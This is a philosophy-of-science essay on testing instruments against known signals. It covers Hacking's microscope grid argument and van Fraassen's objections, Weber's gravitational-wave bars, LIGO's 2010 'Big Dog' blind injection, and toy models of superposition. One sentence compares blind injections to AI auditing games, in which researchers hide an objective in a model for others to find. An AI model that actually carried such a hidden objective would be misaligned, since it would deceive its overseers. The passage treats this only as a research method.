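1. People drew the pattern at a size that anyone can see, and made the disc so that it would have that pattern.
2. The process that shrinks the drawing and lays down the metal is reliable.
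3. Many kinds of microscope, using unrelated physical processes, show the squares and letters of the original drawing.
4. If the disc did not have the pattern, this agreement would be a gigantic coincidence.
5. So the disc has the pattern, and the microscopes that show it are showing what is there.

Hacking writes that anyone who rejects the conclusion would have to invoke "a malign Cartesian demon of the microscope", a reference to the deceiver Descartes imagined to see what he could doubt.

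The argument from coincidence uses only the kind of agreement in premise 3. It requires no knowledge of how the object was made, so it applies to dense bodies, which nobody had drawn beforehand. The grid argument also uses the drawing, which matters when microscopes share a fault. If every microscope in a laboratory doubled the number of fine lines, as Abbe's did when he blocked some of the light, they would all agree. Only comparison with the drawing would reveal the error, as comparison with Nobert's numbers had revealed Woodward's false lines.

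### Does the argument go in a circle?

Van Fraassen replied in 1985. His main objection, according to Kusch's *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (2015), was that the grid argument is circular. To know that the microscope's image is faithful, Hacking has to know that the shrinking preserved the pattern, but part of his evidence for that is the microscope's image. Hacking leaves himself open to this objection when he says that he knows the manufacturing process is reliable "because we can check the results with the microscope". In *Critical Notice* (1988), a review of the volume containing van Fraassen's reply, Duncan and Lugg agree that Hacking assumes without argument that the photographic process yields microscopic grids.

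One answer to the objection is to check the shrinking process at sizes people can see without a microscope. A technician can shrink the drawing by factors of 2, 5, 10 and 20, compare each copy with the original by eye, and then use the same equipment to shrink it one step further. The photographic process does not depend on human eyesight, so there is no obvious reason for it to start failing at the size where people can no longer read the letters.

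The step from what the eye can resolve to the size of the grid is also short. Grids for electron microscopes are commonly about 3 millimetres across, with squares that repeat every 60 to 250 micrometres, and a good eye can separate lines roughly 100 micrometres apart. Photographic reduction must fail at some size, because film has grain and light diffracts, and checks by eye cannot establish exactly where. Although these checks are good evidence for the grid, they would be poor evidence for Nobert's finest lines, which are more than 500 times closer together than the squares of even a fine grid.

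A technician could also check the spacing without forming an image of the grid. A regular grid splits a narrow beam of light into separate beams, as Abbe's gratings did. With red laser light of 0.633 micrometres and squares that repeat every 63.5 micrometres, these beams make spots about 5 centimetres apart on a wall 5 metres away, which anyone can measure with a ruler. The technician can establish how the spot spacing depends on the grid spacing by using coarser grids, whose spacing can be measured by eye. This supports premise 2 without a microscope, though it does not verify the letters.

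Both checks extrapolate from visible grids to finer ones, and van Fraassen may refuse to extrapolate. *Constructive Empiricism (2023)*, a draft book chapter on his philosophy, argues that his position rests on an absolute scepticism about inductive inference, and quotes him as denying any "purely epistemic warrant for going beyond our evidence". If this reading is right, his doubt would extend well beyond microscopes, even to a prediction about the next full-size drawing. Someone who accepts ordinary extrapolation but rejects extrapolation to finer grids has to explain why the limits of human eyesight should affect how a camera performs.

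Another reply uses the microscope without assuming that either it or the shrinking is faithful. Suppose someone gives each a 50% chance of being faithful, independently of the other. If either is unfaithful, the chance of seeing exactly the letters someone drew is small, say 1 in 1,000.

| Shrinking | Microscope | Probability before looking | Chance of seeing the drawn letters | Probability after seeing them |
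|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | 0.25 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The same test makes the observer confident in both the microscope and the process that made the grid. This reasoning is not circular, because the test could have failed. A scrambled image would have been evidence that at least one of them was faulty.

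The weak point is the bottom row, because the errors of two unfaithful devices can cancel. If the lens that shrinks the drawing squeezes its edges, and a similar lens in the microscope stretches them by the same amount, the letters look right. If two unfaithful devices had a 50 per cent chance of cancelling in this way, the probability that both are faithful would rise only to about 0.67. Using several very different microscopes helps, since one distortion in the grid is unlikely to cancel the different faults of all of them.

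Van Fraassen would probably object to the third column instead. The 2023 chapter quotes him arguing that evidence gives people significant theoretical opinions only if their prior opinions had significant theoretical content. Someone who declines to assign any starting probability to the microscope's being faithful will not change their mind because of the table. That position seems coherent to me, but it amounts to declining to have one's view tested, and I don't see how it exposes a fault in the grid.

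### Adjusted microscopes and faithful images

Van Fraassen also suggested that microscopes may agree because people have made them agree. If a maker adjusts a new instrument until its pictures match those of an older one, the new instrument does not provide independent evidence. Beginners with a *Podura* scale did something similar when they adjusted the focus and lighting until they saw the marks they had read about.

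This objection undermines agreement on the specimens people used to adjust the microscopes, but it has much less force for a new specimen. A maker can match the focus, magnification and contrast of two microscopes in advance, but cannot set them to show five dots in the right places in a slice that nobody has examined yet. Skaer also expected the pictures to disagree.

People can also produce agreement by choosing which instruments to count. Hacking mentions that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. If a microscopist keeps the techniques that show them and dismisses the rest as unsuitable, the remaining techniques will all agree. To avoid this, the microscopist needs a reason to expect a dismissed technique to miss the bodies, preferably stated before looking.

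The same worry limits how the grid can be used. If technicians calibrate each microscope on the grid by adjusting it until the letters look right, the agreement in premise 3 is no longer evidence that the grid has those letters. They would need other evidence, such as the checks at visible sizes.

Van Fraassen's remaining alternative was that similar mechanisms, given the same input, will produce similar images whether or not those images are faithful. This concedes that something in the specimen is responsible for the image, so the image is not a pure artefact. But the objection is a good one when the mechanisms really are similar. Hacking counts interference, polarising, phase-contrast and fluorescence microscopes as relying on essentially unrelated aspects of light, but they all form images with lenses of limited aperture, which blur or lose fine detail. Agreement among a dozen light microscopes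 is therefore weaker evidence about the shape of something very small than agreement among a dozen fully independent instruments would be. The electron microscope does not share this limit, so Skaer's comparison is better evidence than a comparison between two light microscopes would have been.

### Public hallucinations

van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, gave a fuller account of what people see in a microscope if they are not seeing small objects. He proposed thinking of the instrument as an engine that creates new observable phenomena, instead of as a window onto an invisible world. His model is the rainbow. Two people standing apart see it in different places, so there is no coloured arch in the sky. Yet a camera can capture it, and it always appears at an angle of 42 degrees, so it isn't private like a dream. He calls such images "public hallucinations".

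Some public hallucinations, such as the reflection of a tree in water, are pictures of real things. An observer can look at both the tree and the reflection and work out how they are related. Van Fraassen argues that with a microscope, people only postulate the corresponding relations between object, image and eye. He wants to show that a rational person may remain agnostic about the images, not that the images are false.

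For large enough specimens, though, people can study those relations. They can look at a coarse wire mesh with the naked eye and then through a weak microscope, much as they look at the tree and then at its reflection. The grid extends this comparison to something slightly too fine for the eye. Van Fraassen also writes that he would not mind very much if readers rejected his view for optical microscopes and kept it for electron microscopes. That would remove most of his case against the grid, because a light microscope easily shows the squares and letters. Anyone who trusts the light microscope can then use the grid to test an electron microscope without circular reasoning.

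Other philosophers have mostly argued about whether people see the specimen itself. According to Kusch, Paul Teller objected in 2001 that a spectroscope produces a separate picture but a microscope does not. In Teller's view, someone looking into the eyepiece sees the tiny hairs of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and not an image of them. Van Fraassen replied that when the same output goes to a projector, people readily say they are seeing an image. He also distinguished what happens to an observer from the observer's spontaneous judgement about it, which can be wrong.

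According to Kusch, Marc Alspector-Kelly took the realist case further in 2004. Seeing a tree also depends on light behaving as expected and on the absence of misleading cues, so he found no reason to treat the microscope differently. He held that whether we ordinarily say someone "sees" an object depends on how reliably their experience is connected to it and how much of what they seem to see is really there, and electron microscopes can do well on both criteria.

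Kusch, defending van Fraassen, argues that a realist theory has already shaped how Teller, Hacking and Alspector-Kelly experience looking through a microscope. In his view, this is why they find it obvious that they are seeing small objects, and why the circularity in the grid argument is easy to overlook. This may explain some of their confidence, but it doesn't explain why Skaer changed his mind, because he expected an artefact and was persuaded by a match between two photographs that anyone could compare by eye.

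In *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, Seager (1995) calls van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". He tries to strengthen the reply by comparing scientists' immersion in a theory, including their work with instruments, to entering a virtual reality. Someone can act skilfully inside a virtual world without believing that its objects exist.

Feser (2026), in *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, compares the microscope to a pair of glasses, since people look through glasses at a book rather than at an image in the glasses. He adds that if a microscope image is a copy, as van Fraassen's later classification appears to allow, it must copy something real. But Kusch notes that van Fraassen put the microscope image in brackets in that classification to signal that he was leaving the question open.

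A common complaint about constructive empiricism is that it makes much of natural science unknowable, because scientists can detect so many things only with instruments. Votsis sets out to answer this complaint in *Grounded Empiricism*. *Expanding the Empirical Realm* replies that constructive empiricism entails nothing about what people can know. On that reading, Hacking could be right that it is reasonable to believe in the grid even if van Fraassen is right that nobody is obliged to.

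Much of the practical testing of a microscope doesn't require settling this. An agnostic can still check whether a mark disappears under a different instrument or preparation, because that is a fact about visible pictures. The agnostic would predict the same pictures as a realist and discard the same unreliable ones.

### From a metal grid to a small body in a cell

Even if the grid argument succeeds completely, its conclusion is about a metal grid. How far that success extends to a dense body depends on the similarity premise, and Hacking says little about this. Van Fraassen noticed a gap of this kind. Duncan and Lugg quote his remark that an electron is "so unimaginably different" from the little grid Hacking can hold with tweezers. A dense body is less different from the grid than an electron is, but the differences are still large.

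| | Metal grid | Dense body |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Squares repeat every 60 to 250 micrometres | Typically 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres across |
| Contrast | Bars block the beam almost completely | Dark enough to stand out from the rest of the platelet without staining |
| Shape | The observer knows it in advance | Nobody knows it in advance |
| Surroundings | Empty space between the bars | Other cell material |
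| Preparation | Little risk of damage | Cutting, drying or staining may alter it |

If a microscope shows the grid's letters correctly, it is not reversing or badly distorting them, and comparing the squares with the drawing gives its magnification. These checks don't show whether it can resolve something hundreds of times smaller than a square. Nobert's plates were a much better test of resolution, because the lines on the finest plates were closer together than a dense body is wide.

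Contrast can matter too. Dense bodies stand out clearly, but many other structures in a cell are much fainter. Suppose an instrument counts an average of 1,000 electrons at each point of an empty area. Random variation in such a count is about the square root of the average, here 32. Behind a metal bar the count falls nearly to zero, a drop of more than 30 times the random variation, so the instrument will hardly ever miss a bar. A faint body that stops 5 per cent of the electrons lowers the count by 50, only about 1.6 times the random variation. Nearly 6 per cent of empty points would look at least as dark by chance, which means almost 600 false alarms in a picture of 10,000 empty points.

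Averaging over neighbouring points would make the faint body much easier to detect. If the body covers 25 points, it lowers their total count by 1,250 from 25,000, which is nearly eight times the random variation of about 158. But a technician who had tested the instrument only on metal bars would have had no reason to find out whether averaging was necessary. A better test object for faint structures would be a series of dots of known size and faintness, set in material like the inside of a cell, together with similar material containing no dots.

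An ordinary grid already provides a partial negative control, because some of its squares contain no specimen. If dots like Skaer's appeared in those squares, they could hardly be parts of a platelet. But artefacts that arise only when cell material is present would not appear there.

The grid argument therefore gives rather little direct support to belief in dense bodies. Skaer's comparison gives more, because he made it on the platelets themselves. It doesn't depend on how similar a platelet is to a metal grid, but there is no drawing to check the answer against.

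### Intervening, and the limits Hacking set

Hacking based his confidence in microscopes on what people do with them as well as on the pictures they produce. He writes that the first lesson about microscopes is that people learn to see with them by doing things. In his example, a microscopist injects fluid into one part of a cell. Under the microscope, a glass needle jerks through the cell wall, and fluid oozes from its tip as the microscopist turns a screw on a plunger large enough to see and hold.

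Like Skaer's comparison, this tests the microscope on the specimen of interest. It also lets the microscopist predict a change in the picture and then cause it. According to Kusch, van Fraassen's 1985 reply did not address this argument. Kusch himself answers that only someone who already accepts realism would describe the microscopist as observing herself manipulating tiny structures. An agnostic could say that turning a visible screw produces a predictable change in a visible image. That description is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the change appears in that part of the picture, and van Fraassen would deny that he needs to explain it.

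Hacking also holds that people learn to recognise artefacts much more through practice than through optical theory. Interference microscopes produce false fringes around objects, and a biologist can learn to disregard them without knowing why they occur. He supports this with a story from the philosopher Heinz Post about the field emission microscope. Scientists first thought that its pictures of large molecules were essentially shadows, and they went on trusting the pictures after concluding that they were diffraction patterns.

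This shows that their confidence did not depend on the first theory, though it doesn't show that the confidence was justified. A reviewer of *Representing and Intervening* in the London Review of Books wondered whether Hacking had an argument for realism at all, "as opposed to a psychological observation about what convinces us". The remark fits Post's story quite well, but it fits the case of the dense bodies less well because that comparison could have given the opposite result.

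Hacking claimed less for these arguments than his line about the demon suggests. He writes that seeing the same structure with several different physical systems is an excellent but not conclusive reason to call it real. For example, someone who sees dark patches on a hot road from several angles, always in the same place, will conclude that they are puddles and may still be wrong. He describes the argument from coincidence as one element among several, alongside experimental work and an understanding of what the structures do.

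Biochemistry was especially important to Hacking. He thought microscopy alone would never reveal everything about dense bodies, and he pointed to instruments that combined an electron microscope with a spectroscopic analyser to identify the elements in these bodies. He also repeated the molecular biologist G. S. Stent's story about a 1947 issue of *Life* magazine, whose cover showed an electron micrograph labelled as the first photograph of the gene. Stent thought the label made no sense, because biologists did not yet understand what a gene was.

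## Substitute signals in gravitational-wave detectors

Skaer could put the same platelet under two microscopes, and the maker of a metal grid could compare it with a drawing, but physicists looking for gravitational waves had neither advantage. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that violent events in space send out waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. Nobody directly detected one before 2015, and nobody can make a detectable one in a laboratory. Physicists therefore tested their detectors with substitute signals, such as electrical pulses of known energy, and in the 1970s they argued about whether a pulse was enough like a gravitational wave.

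### Weber's bars

In about 1955, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, began thinking about how to detect gravitational waves, as Trimble (2017) recalls in *Wired by Weber*. He published a scheme for detecting them in 1960. According to Bartusiak (2000), in *Bars and Measures*, Freeman Dyson later encouraged him by calculating that a collapsing star would give a far stronger signal than physicists had expected.

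Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder about 1.5 metres long, hung from a wire in a vacuum. A passing wave accelerates different parts of the bar by different amounts. A wave that contains the bar's natural frequency, about 1,660 cycles per second, changes how strongly the bar rings, and crystals on the bar turn the vibration into a voltage. The effect is tiny. *Detection of gravitational radiation* explains that the energy a bar absorbs is proportional to its mass times (v/c)², where v is the speed of sound in the bar and c is the speed of light. For aluminium, (v/c)² is about 3 in 10 billion.

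Heat also makes the bar vibrate, so a sudden change in one bar is weak evidence of a gravitational wave. Weber ran two bars far apart and looked for sudden changes in both at the same moment. To estimate how many coincidences would occur by chance, he compared the two records again with one delayed, so that real simultaneous events no longer lined up. Suppose each bar shows 200 sudden changes a day at random times, and two changes count as coincident if they fall in the same second. Chance would then produce 200 × 200 / 86,400 coincidences a day, or roughly one every two days.

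According to Feiten's seminar slides, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected about seven peaks a day. Many physicists were sceptical, partly because waves that strong and frequent implied that the universe was using itself up implausibly fast. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

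### Known pulses and two ways of analysing them

A group that detects no gravitational waves may have a poor detector. To rule this out, some of Weber's critics applied electrostatic pulses of known energy to their bars and checked whether they could recover the pulses from the data. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his, and much of the argument was then about how each side analysed its data.

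Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm, which looked for sudden changes in the vibration's energy. The critics used a linear algorithm, which also took account of the phase, the point the vibration has reached in its cycle. Phase matters because the bar is already vibrating when the pulse arrives. Suppose the amplitude of that vibration is 3 units, and the pulse alone would produce an amplitude of 1. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

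| When the pulse arrives | Energy before | Energy after | Change in energy | Change found from amplitude and phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In step with the vibration | 9 | 16 | +7 | 1 |
| A quarter of a cycle out of step | 9 | 10 | +1 | 1 |
| Exactly out of step | 9 | 4 | −5 | 1 |

The same pulse can raise the energy, lower it or barely change it, so a method that uses phase has a clear advantage for short pulses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critics could detect their calibration pulses with the linear algorithm, but neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with Weber's procedure.

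Weber accepted the electrostatic test, which showed that his nonlinear algorithm did worse on short pulses. But he believed the algorithm did better on gravitational waves, so he concluded that the waves could not be short pulses. He suggested that they lasted longer than people expected and that the algorithm was more efficient at finding long ones. In effect, he denied the similarity premise, that the pulse resembles the wave in every respect that affects the detector.

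### Collins and the experimenters' regress

In *Changing Order* (1985), Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists between 1972 and 1976, used the dispute to illustrate a general problem he called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists have to build a good detector and look. But they can tell whether a detector is good only by whether it gives the correct result, which depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. This circularity causes little trouble with something like a laser, because the builder knows what a working laser does, but it becomes a problem when the phenomenon itself is in dispute.

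The critics calibrated with pulses whose timing and strength they knew, but Collins argued that this did not have to settle the question, because calibration assumes "near identity of effect between the surrogate signal and the unknown signal". People usually find this assumption too obvious to mention, but they can challenge it in a dispute. In his own summary of the chapter, Collins says that Weber could have defended his claims for longer by refusing to accept electrostatic calibration.

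One researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and he tried to calibrate his detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks that Weber could have rejected this substitute too. A gravitational wave at 1,660 cycles per second is about 180 kilometres long, so a rotating bar in the same laboratory acts on the detector almost entirely through ordinary gravitational attraction. If the rotating bar were far enough away to act mainly through waves, its signal would be too weak to detect.

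Collins concluded that calibration ends an argument only when people agree to limit how they will interpret the results. He also reported that physicists judged each other's experiments partly by reputation, personality, university and nationality, and inferred that no set of scientific criteria could settle which findings were valid. Feiten points out that that conclusion doesn't follow, because people can use bad reasons when good ones are also available.

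### Franklin's reply

The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed with Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a paper he republished in 1999. He regards calibration as a legitimate strategy and thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs. They had also tried Weber's nonlinear algorithm on their own data and searched specifically for long pulses, but neither check produced evidence for his claims.

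These searches matter because they tested Weber's explanation. If the waves were long and his algorithm was good at finding them, the critics should have found them when they used it. They didn't, and that result doesn't depend on assuming that a wave resembles a short electrical pulse.

Weber's positive results also had problems. He admitted a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences between his detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors from data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. This was an accidental negative control, because the records could not contain simultaneous events. His procedure found some anyway. This one case doesn't explain all his results, but it is direct evidence that the procedure could produce false alarms.

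Richard Garwin, one of the critics, made another argument in a December 1974 letter to Physics Today. Weber's published coincidences fell within a single interval of 0.1 seconds, but his equipment passed a band of frequencies only 1.6 cycles per second wide, and a filter that narrow spreads a sudden change over a longer time. Garwin's colleague James Levine simulated Weber's apparatus and algorithm as well as the published information allowed, and found that coincident pulses spread well beyond one interval. Garwin's conclusion applied to any mechanical disturbance of the bars, so his argument needed assumptions about Weber's equipment but hardly any about what a gravitational wave looks like.

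Weber answered that his knowledge rested on other data, including real-time counts and pen-and-ink records. Garwin replied in *More on gravity waves*, a November 1975 letter in Physics Today, that Weber had not published this evidence.

### How much of the regress remains

Collins is right that the electrical pulses could not settle the matter alone. They tested how the equipment and the analysis handled a change in the bar's vibration, but physicists still had to rely on theory to predict how a gravitational wave would make the bar vibrate.

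However, some differences between a pulse and a wave are more serious than others. If the detector records only one mode of vibration, two brief forces that leave the bar with the same amplitude and phase will produce the same output afterwards. Where a force acts affects how strongly the bar rings, but physicists can calculate this effect with ordinary mechanics. The objection about pulses at the end of the bar is therefore weaker than it first appears. A difference in duration is more serious because it can change which algorithm works better, but the critics tested for that.

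Nobody could easily test whether gravitational waves interact with metal in some way that general relativity does not predict. Collins notes that a theory Weber proposed in 1984 would seem to rule out the rotating-mass calibrations as substitutes for the waves. But an unexpectedly strong interaction should also help other groups with similar bars. To explain why only Weber saw the waves, his supporters would have needed some further difference, such as waves confined to the frequencies at which his bar was sensitive.

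Collins can correctly reply that every one of these checks relies on assumptions that a determined supporter could reject, and Franklin's list of reasons does not refute this. But the supporter has to reject more and more assumptions, including some unrelated to gravitational waves, such as the accuracy of the clocks. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that physicists stop the regress in practice by adopting tentative assumptions, which later results may force them to revise. This gives a reasonable basis for accepting a calibration without making it certain.

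Collins and Franklin also disagree less than their argument suggests. Collins denies having claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, grants that the case was unusual, because it is normally clear whether a substitute signal is adequate. They still disagree, largely about what persuaded the scientific community. In another summary, Collins says that the published null results were ambivalent until Garwin stated plainly that Weber was wrong, which seemed to prompt others to do the same. That may well be how the argument ended, but Garwin could still have had good reasons.

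### The Big Dog

By 2010 physicists were using much larger detectors. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, had one at Hanford in Washington State and another at Livingston in Louisiana. Each sent laser light along two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms and compared the light reflected by mirrors at their ends. A gravitational wave changes the lengths of the two arms by different amounts. The detectors could sense movements of about a ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton. LIGO shared its data with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy.

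The analysts regularly practised on simulated signals. They had also agreed to what they called blind injections, in which a few selected colleagues could secretly insert some signals, or none, and keep the details in an envelope until the searches were complete. Blind injections can test things that other injections don't.

| Type of test | What someone does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software injection | Adds a simulated signal to recorded data | The search program |
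| Announced hardware injection | Moves the mirrors as a wave is expected to move them | The search program and the detector's response |
| Blind hardware injection | Moves the mirrors in the same way, without telling the analysts | All of the above, together with the analysts' checks, judgement and decision to publish |

An earlier blind injection had shown why the third kind of test is useful. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that someone inserted a signal while ground movement at Livingston was high. The search program detected it, but a rule for discarding data from disturbed periods removed it from the main list of candidates. The organisers revealed the injection before the analysts had checked the discarded periods, so nobody could find out whether the analysts would have recovered the signal unprompted.

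On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal of rising frequency, the kind physicists expected from two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The analysts noticed it within minutes. They didn't know whether it was real, but they alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. That area included the constellation Canis Major, so the signal became known as the Big Dog.

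To estimate how often noise could produce such a signal, the analysts used the same basic idea as Weber's time delay. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes shifting the data from one site by every possible multiple of five seconds. Four months of data gave the equivalent of about 200,000 years of accidental coincidences. Five of these coincidences were at least as strong as the Big Dog, a rate of one every 40,000 years. The analysts had searched six combinations of mass range and detectors, so they multiplied the rate by six to get about one false alarm every 7,000 years.

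All five of those coincidences paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. Without that signal, no accidental coincidence was as strong. But the signal belonged in an estimate of the noise only if it was noise itself, rather than a real wave. The analysts faced a small version of Collins's regress, and they dealt with it by quoting the estimate that was less favourable to a discovery.

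The analysts also had to decide whether the signal was related to a loud burst of noise at Livingston nine seconds before it ended. Such bursts occurred 10 to 30 times a day, so the chance of one falling in any given nine seconds was between 1 and 3 in 1,000. But the signal had spent less than four seconds in the detector's sensitive range and did not overlap the burst. After removing the burst and repeating the analysis, they decided that the two were unrelated.

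Not knowing whether a signal had been injected also affected the participants. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one participant compares it to bidding for an expensive painting that might be a forgery. In a talk filed by LIGO (2017), the speaker describes two opposite temptations, to promote the event in the hope of a Nobel prize or to dismiss it as a fake and get some sleep. Because the event might have been an injection, people who leaned either way had a reason to question their view.

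### Opening the envelope

The collaborations drafted a paper announcing evidence for the merger of two black holes, and a separate committee reviewed the work. The review article *Gravitational Waves* (2012) says that there were still "small inconsistencies and mildly nagging worries". The scientists still voted to submit the paper if the envelope was empty, unanimously according to LIGO's own account. On 14 March 2011, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video, Jay Marx opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog was an injection.

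The analysts had found the signal, but their details did not match those in the envelope, which described a neutron star and a black hole, not two black holes, and placed the source far from Canis Major. Within hours the scientists discovered that the injection team had used old software, which contained an outdated waveform model and gave the signal the wrong sign at some detectors. The sign error made the signal seem to come from a different part of the sky. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) reports another fault, which set part of the waveform's phase to zero.

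The people who knew the answer had not made quite the signal they intended, and the instrument under test helped to expose the mistake. Blaming the answer was reasonable in this case because people could find the faults in the software itself. Blaming it whenever it disagreed with the instrument would defeat the purpose of a test.

The mismatch in masses shows why detecting a signal is easier than identifying its source. A search of this kind measures one combination of the two masses well, the chirp mass, which is (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5). Two black holes of 5.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of 4.7 solar masses. An 18-solar-mass black hole with a 2-solar-mass neutron star has almost the same chirp mass. Analysts need finer details of the waveform to tell these pairs apart, and the faults in the injection damaged those details most.

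According to LIGO's account, the analysis easily recovered the right values once the scientists allowed for the faults. The 2013 paper reports, however, that one model that assumed the objects were not spinning still led to the wrong conclusion that both were black holes. The exercise therefore revealed a weakness in some of the analysis as well as in the injection.

### What the injection could not test

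The injection team moved the mirrors with purpose-built equipment, which tested whether the detectors would record such a movement but not whether a gravitational wave would cause it. The team used theory to decide how the mirrors should move, and the analysts used closely related theory to decide what to search for. An error common to both could have gone unnoticed, much as Weber's critics could have missed a gravitational wave unlike any electrical pulse.

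The test also covered only one kind of event. According to LIGO's account, the first real signal might be a burst from an exploding star, a steady tone from a spinning neutron star or something nobody had anticipated. The scientists' success with the Big Dog was little evidence that they would recognise any of these.

A single injection also could not measure how often the search succeeds, so Abadie and colleagues added many simulated signals with randomly chosen properties to the data. Using blind injections for this would have been impractical, because each convincing one could occupy hundreds of scientists for months.

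The Big Dog also did not test whether the scientists would reject a convincing false signal. The injection team had imitated a wave, so accepting it as a candidate was the right response. Testing this would require a disturbance that looked like a wave in several detectors at once but had a detectable ordinary cause. Time-shifting the data cannot provide this test, because it also separates disturbances that really happened together. Auditing games, in which one team hides an objective in an AI model and others search for it, have a similar limitation if the searchers know that there is always something to find.

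Blind injections also gave scientists one more explanation to rule out when a real signal arrived. On 14 September 2015, LIGO detected a gravitational wave from two merging black holes. One member recalls in LIGO's *New Territory* that he immediately assumed someone had made an injection without marking it, and then suspected the blind injection team. According to a LIGO report from that year, investigators soon established that nobody had injected the signal deliberately, then checked whether anyone could have done so by accident.

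## Toy models with designed features

Researchers who test interpretability methods on toy models can choose everything in the data. They decide which features exist, how often each one occurs and how much it matters, and then check whether a method finds those features in the activations. The Big Dog, by contrast, was a single designed signal added to real detector noise.

Most of this work goes back to a tiny network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues presented in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They wanted to know why a single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer's activations, often responds to several unrelated things. Their explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane, for example, has room for only two directions at right angles but any number of overlapping ones. The overlap causes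 interference, meaning that an active feature also produces a weak reading for every other feature whose direction is close to its own.

### Five features in two dimensions

The input to the toy network is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number m of hidden dimensions and then tries to restore them:

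h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature i.

Column i of W is the direction the network gives to feature i, so anyone can read the directions off the weights. The researchers designed the features, but training produced the directions. The structure counts as known because the network is small enough to inspect completely.

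Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. With it, the features the network stores depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

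Opposite pairs work because an active feature gives its opposite a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. This only partly works for the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, feature 1 has the value 1 and the rest are zero, then the readings before the ReLU are 1 for feature 1, cos 72° (about 0.31) for its two neighbours and cos 144° (about −0.81) for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the two neighbours still read 0.31 when they should read zero.

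A bias of −0.31 removes this interference but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Longer directions can restore the correct reading, but they also increase the overlap. With directions of length r, the reading is r² + b for the active feature and 0.31r² + b for its neighbours, so getting exactly 1 and 0 requires r² = 1/(1 − 0.31), about 1.45, and b of about −0.45. These settings make the readings for weak features too low. A feature with the value 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28, and any feature with a value below 0.31 gives 0.

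Training ends with a bias between zero and the value that would cancel the overlap. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when features are so sparse that only one is active at a time. They proved that the regular pentagon, with a bias in this range, is a critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Minimising their formula numerically for five features gives a length of about 1.17 and a bias of about −0.28, as in the last row of the table.

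| Length of directions | Bias | Reading of a feature with value 1 | Reading of its neighbours | Reading of a feature with value 0.5 | Reading of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.20 | −0.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1.17 | −0.28 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0 |

The bias therefore removes about two-thirds of the interference from a feature at full strength, and all of it from a feature below about two-thirds strength.

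This works only when one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the model with the settings in the last row outputs zero for both, and 0.56 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active together in only about 2 per cent of inputs. If each is active 20 per cent of the time, this happens in 26 per cent of inputs, which is why superposition is useful only when features are sparse.

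In larger versions, with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They suspected that such neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Training in two dimensions often got stuck in worse arrangements, so they fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Designing the features did not guarantee the pentagon, so they had to check the weights for it.

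### Giving a sparse autoencoder a known answer

If a network's features are overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be able to find them. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic activations instead:

1. They choose more directions than there are dimensions, usually at random. These are the true features.
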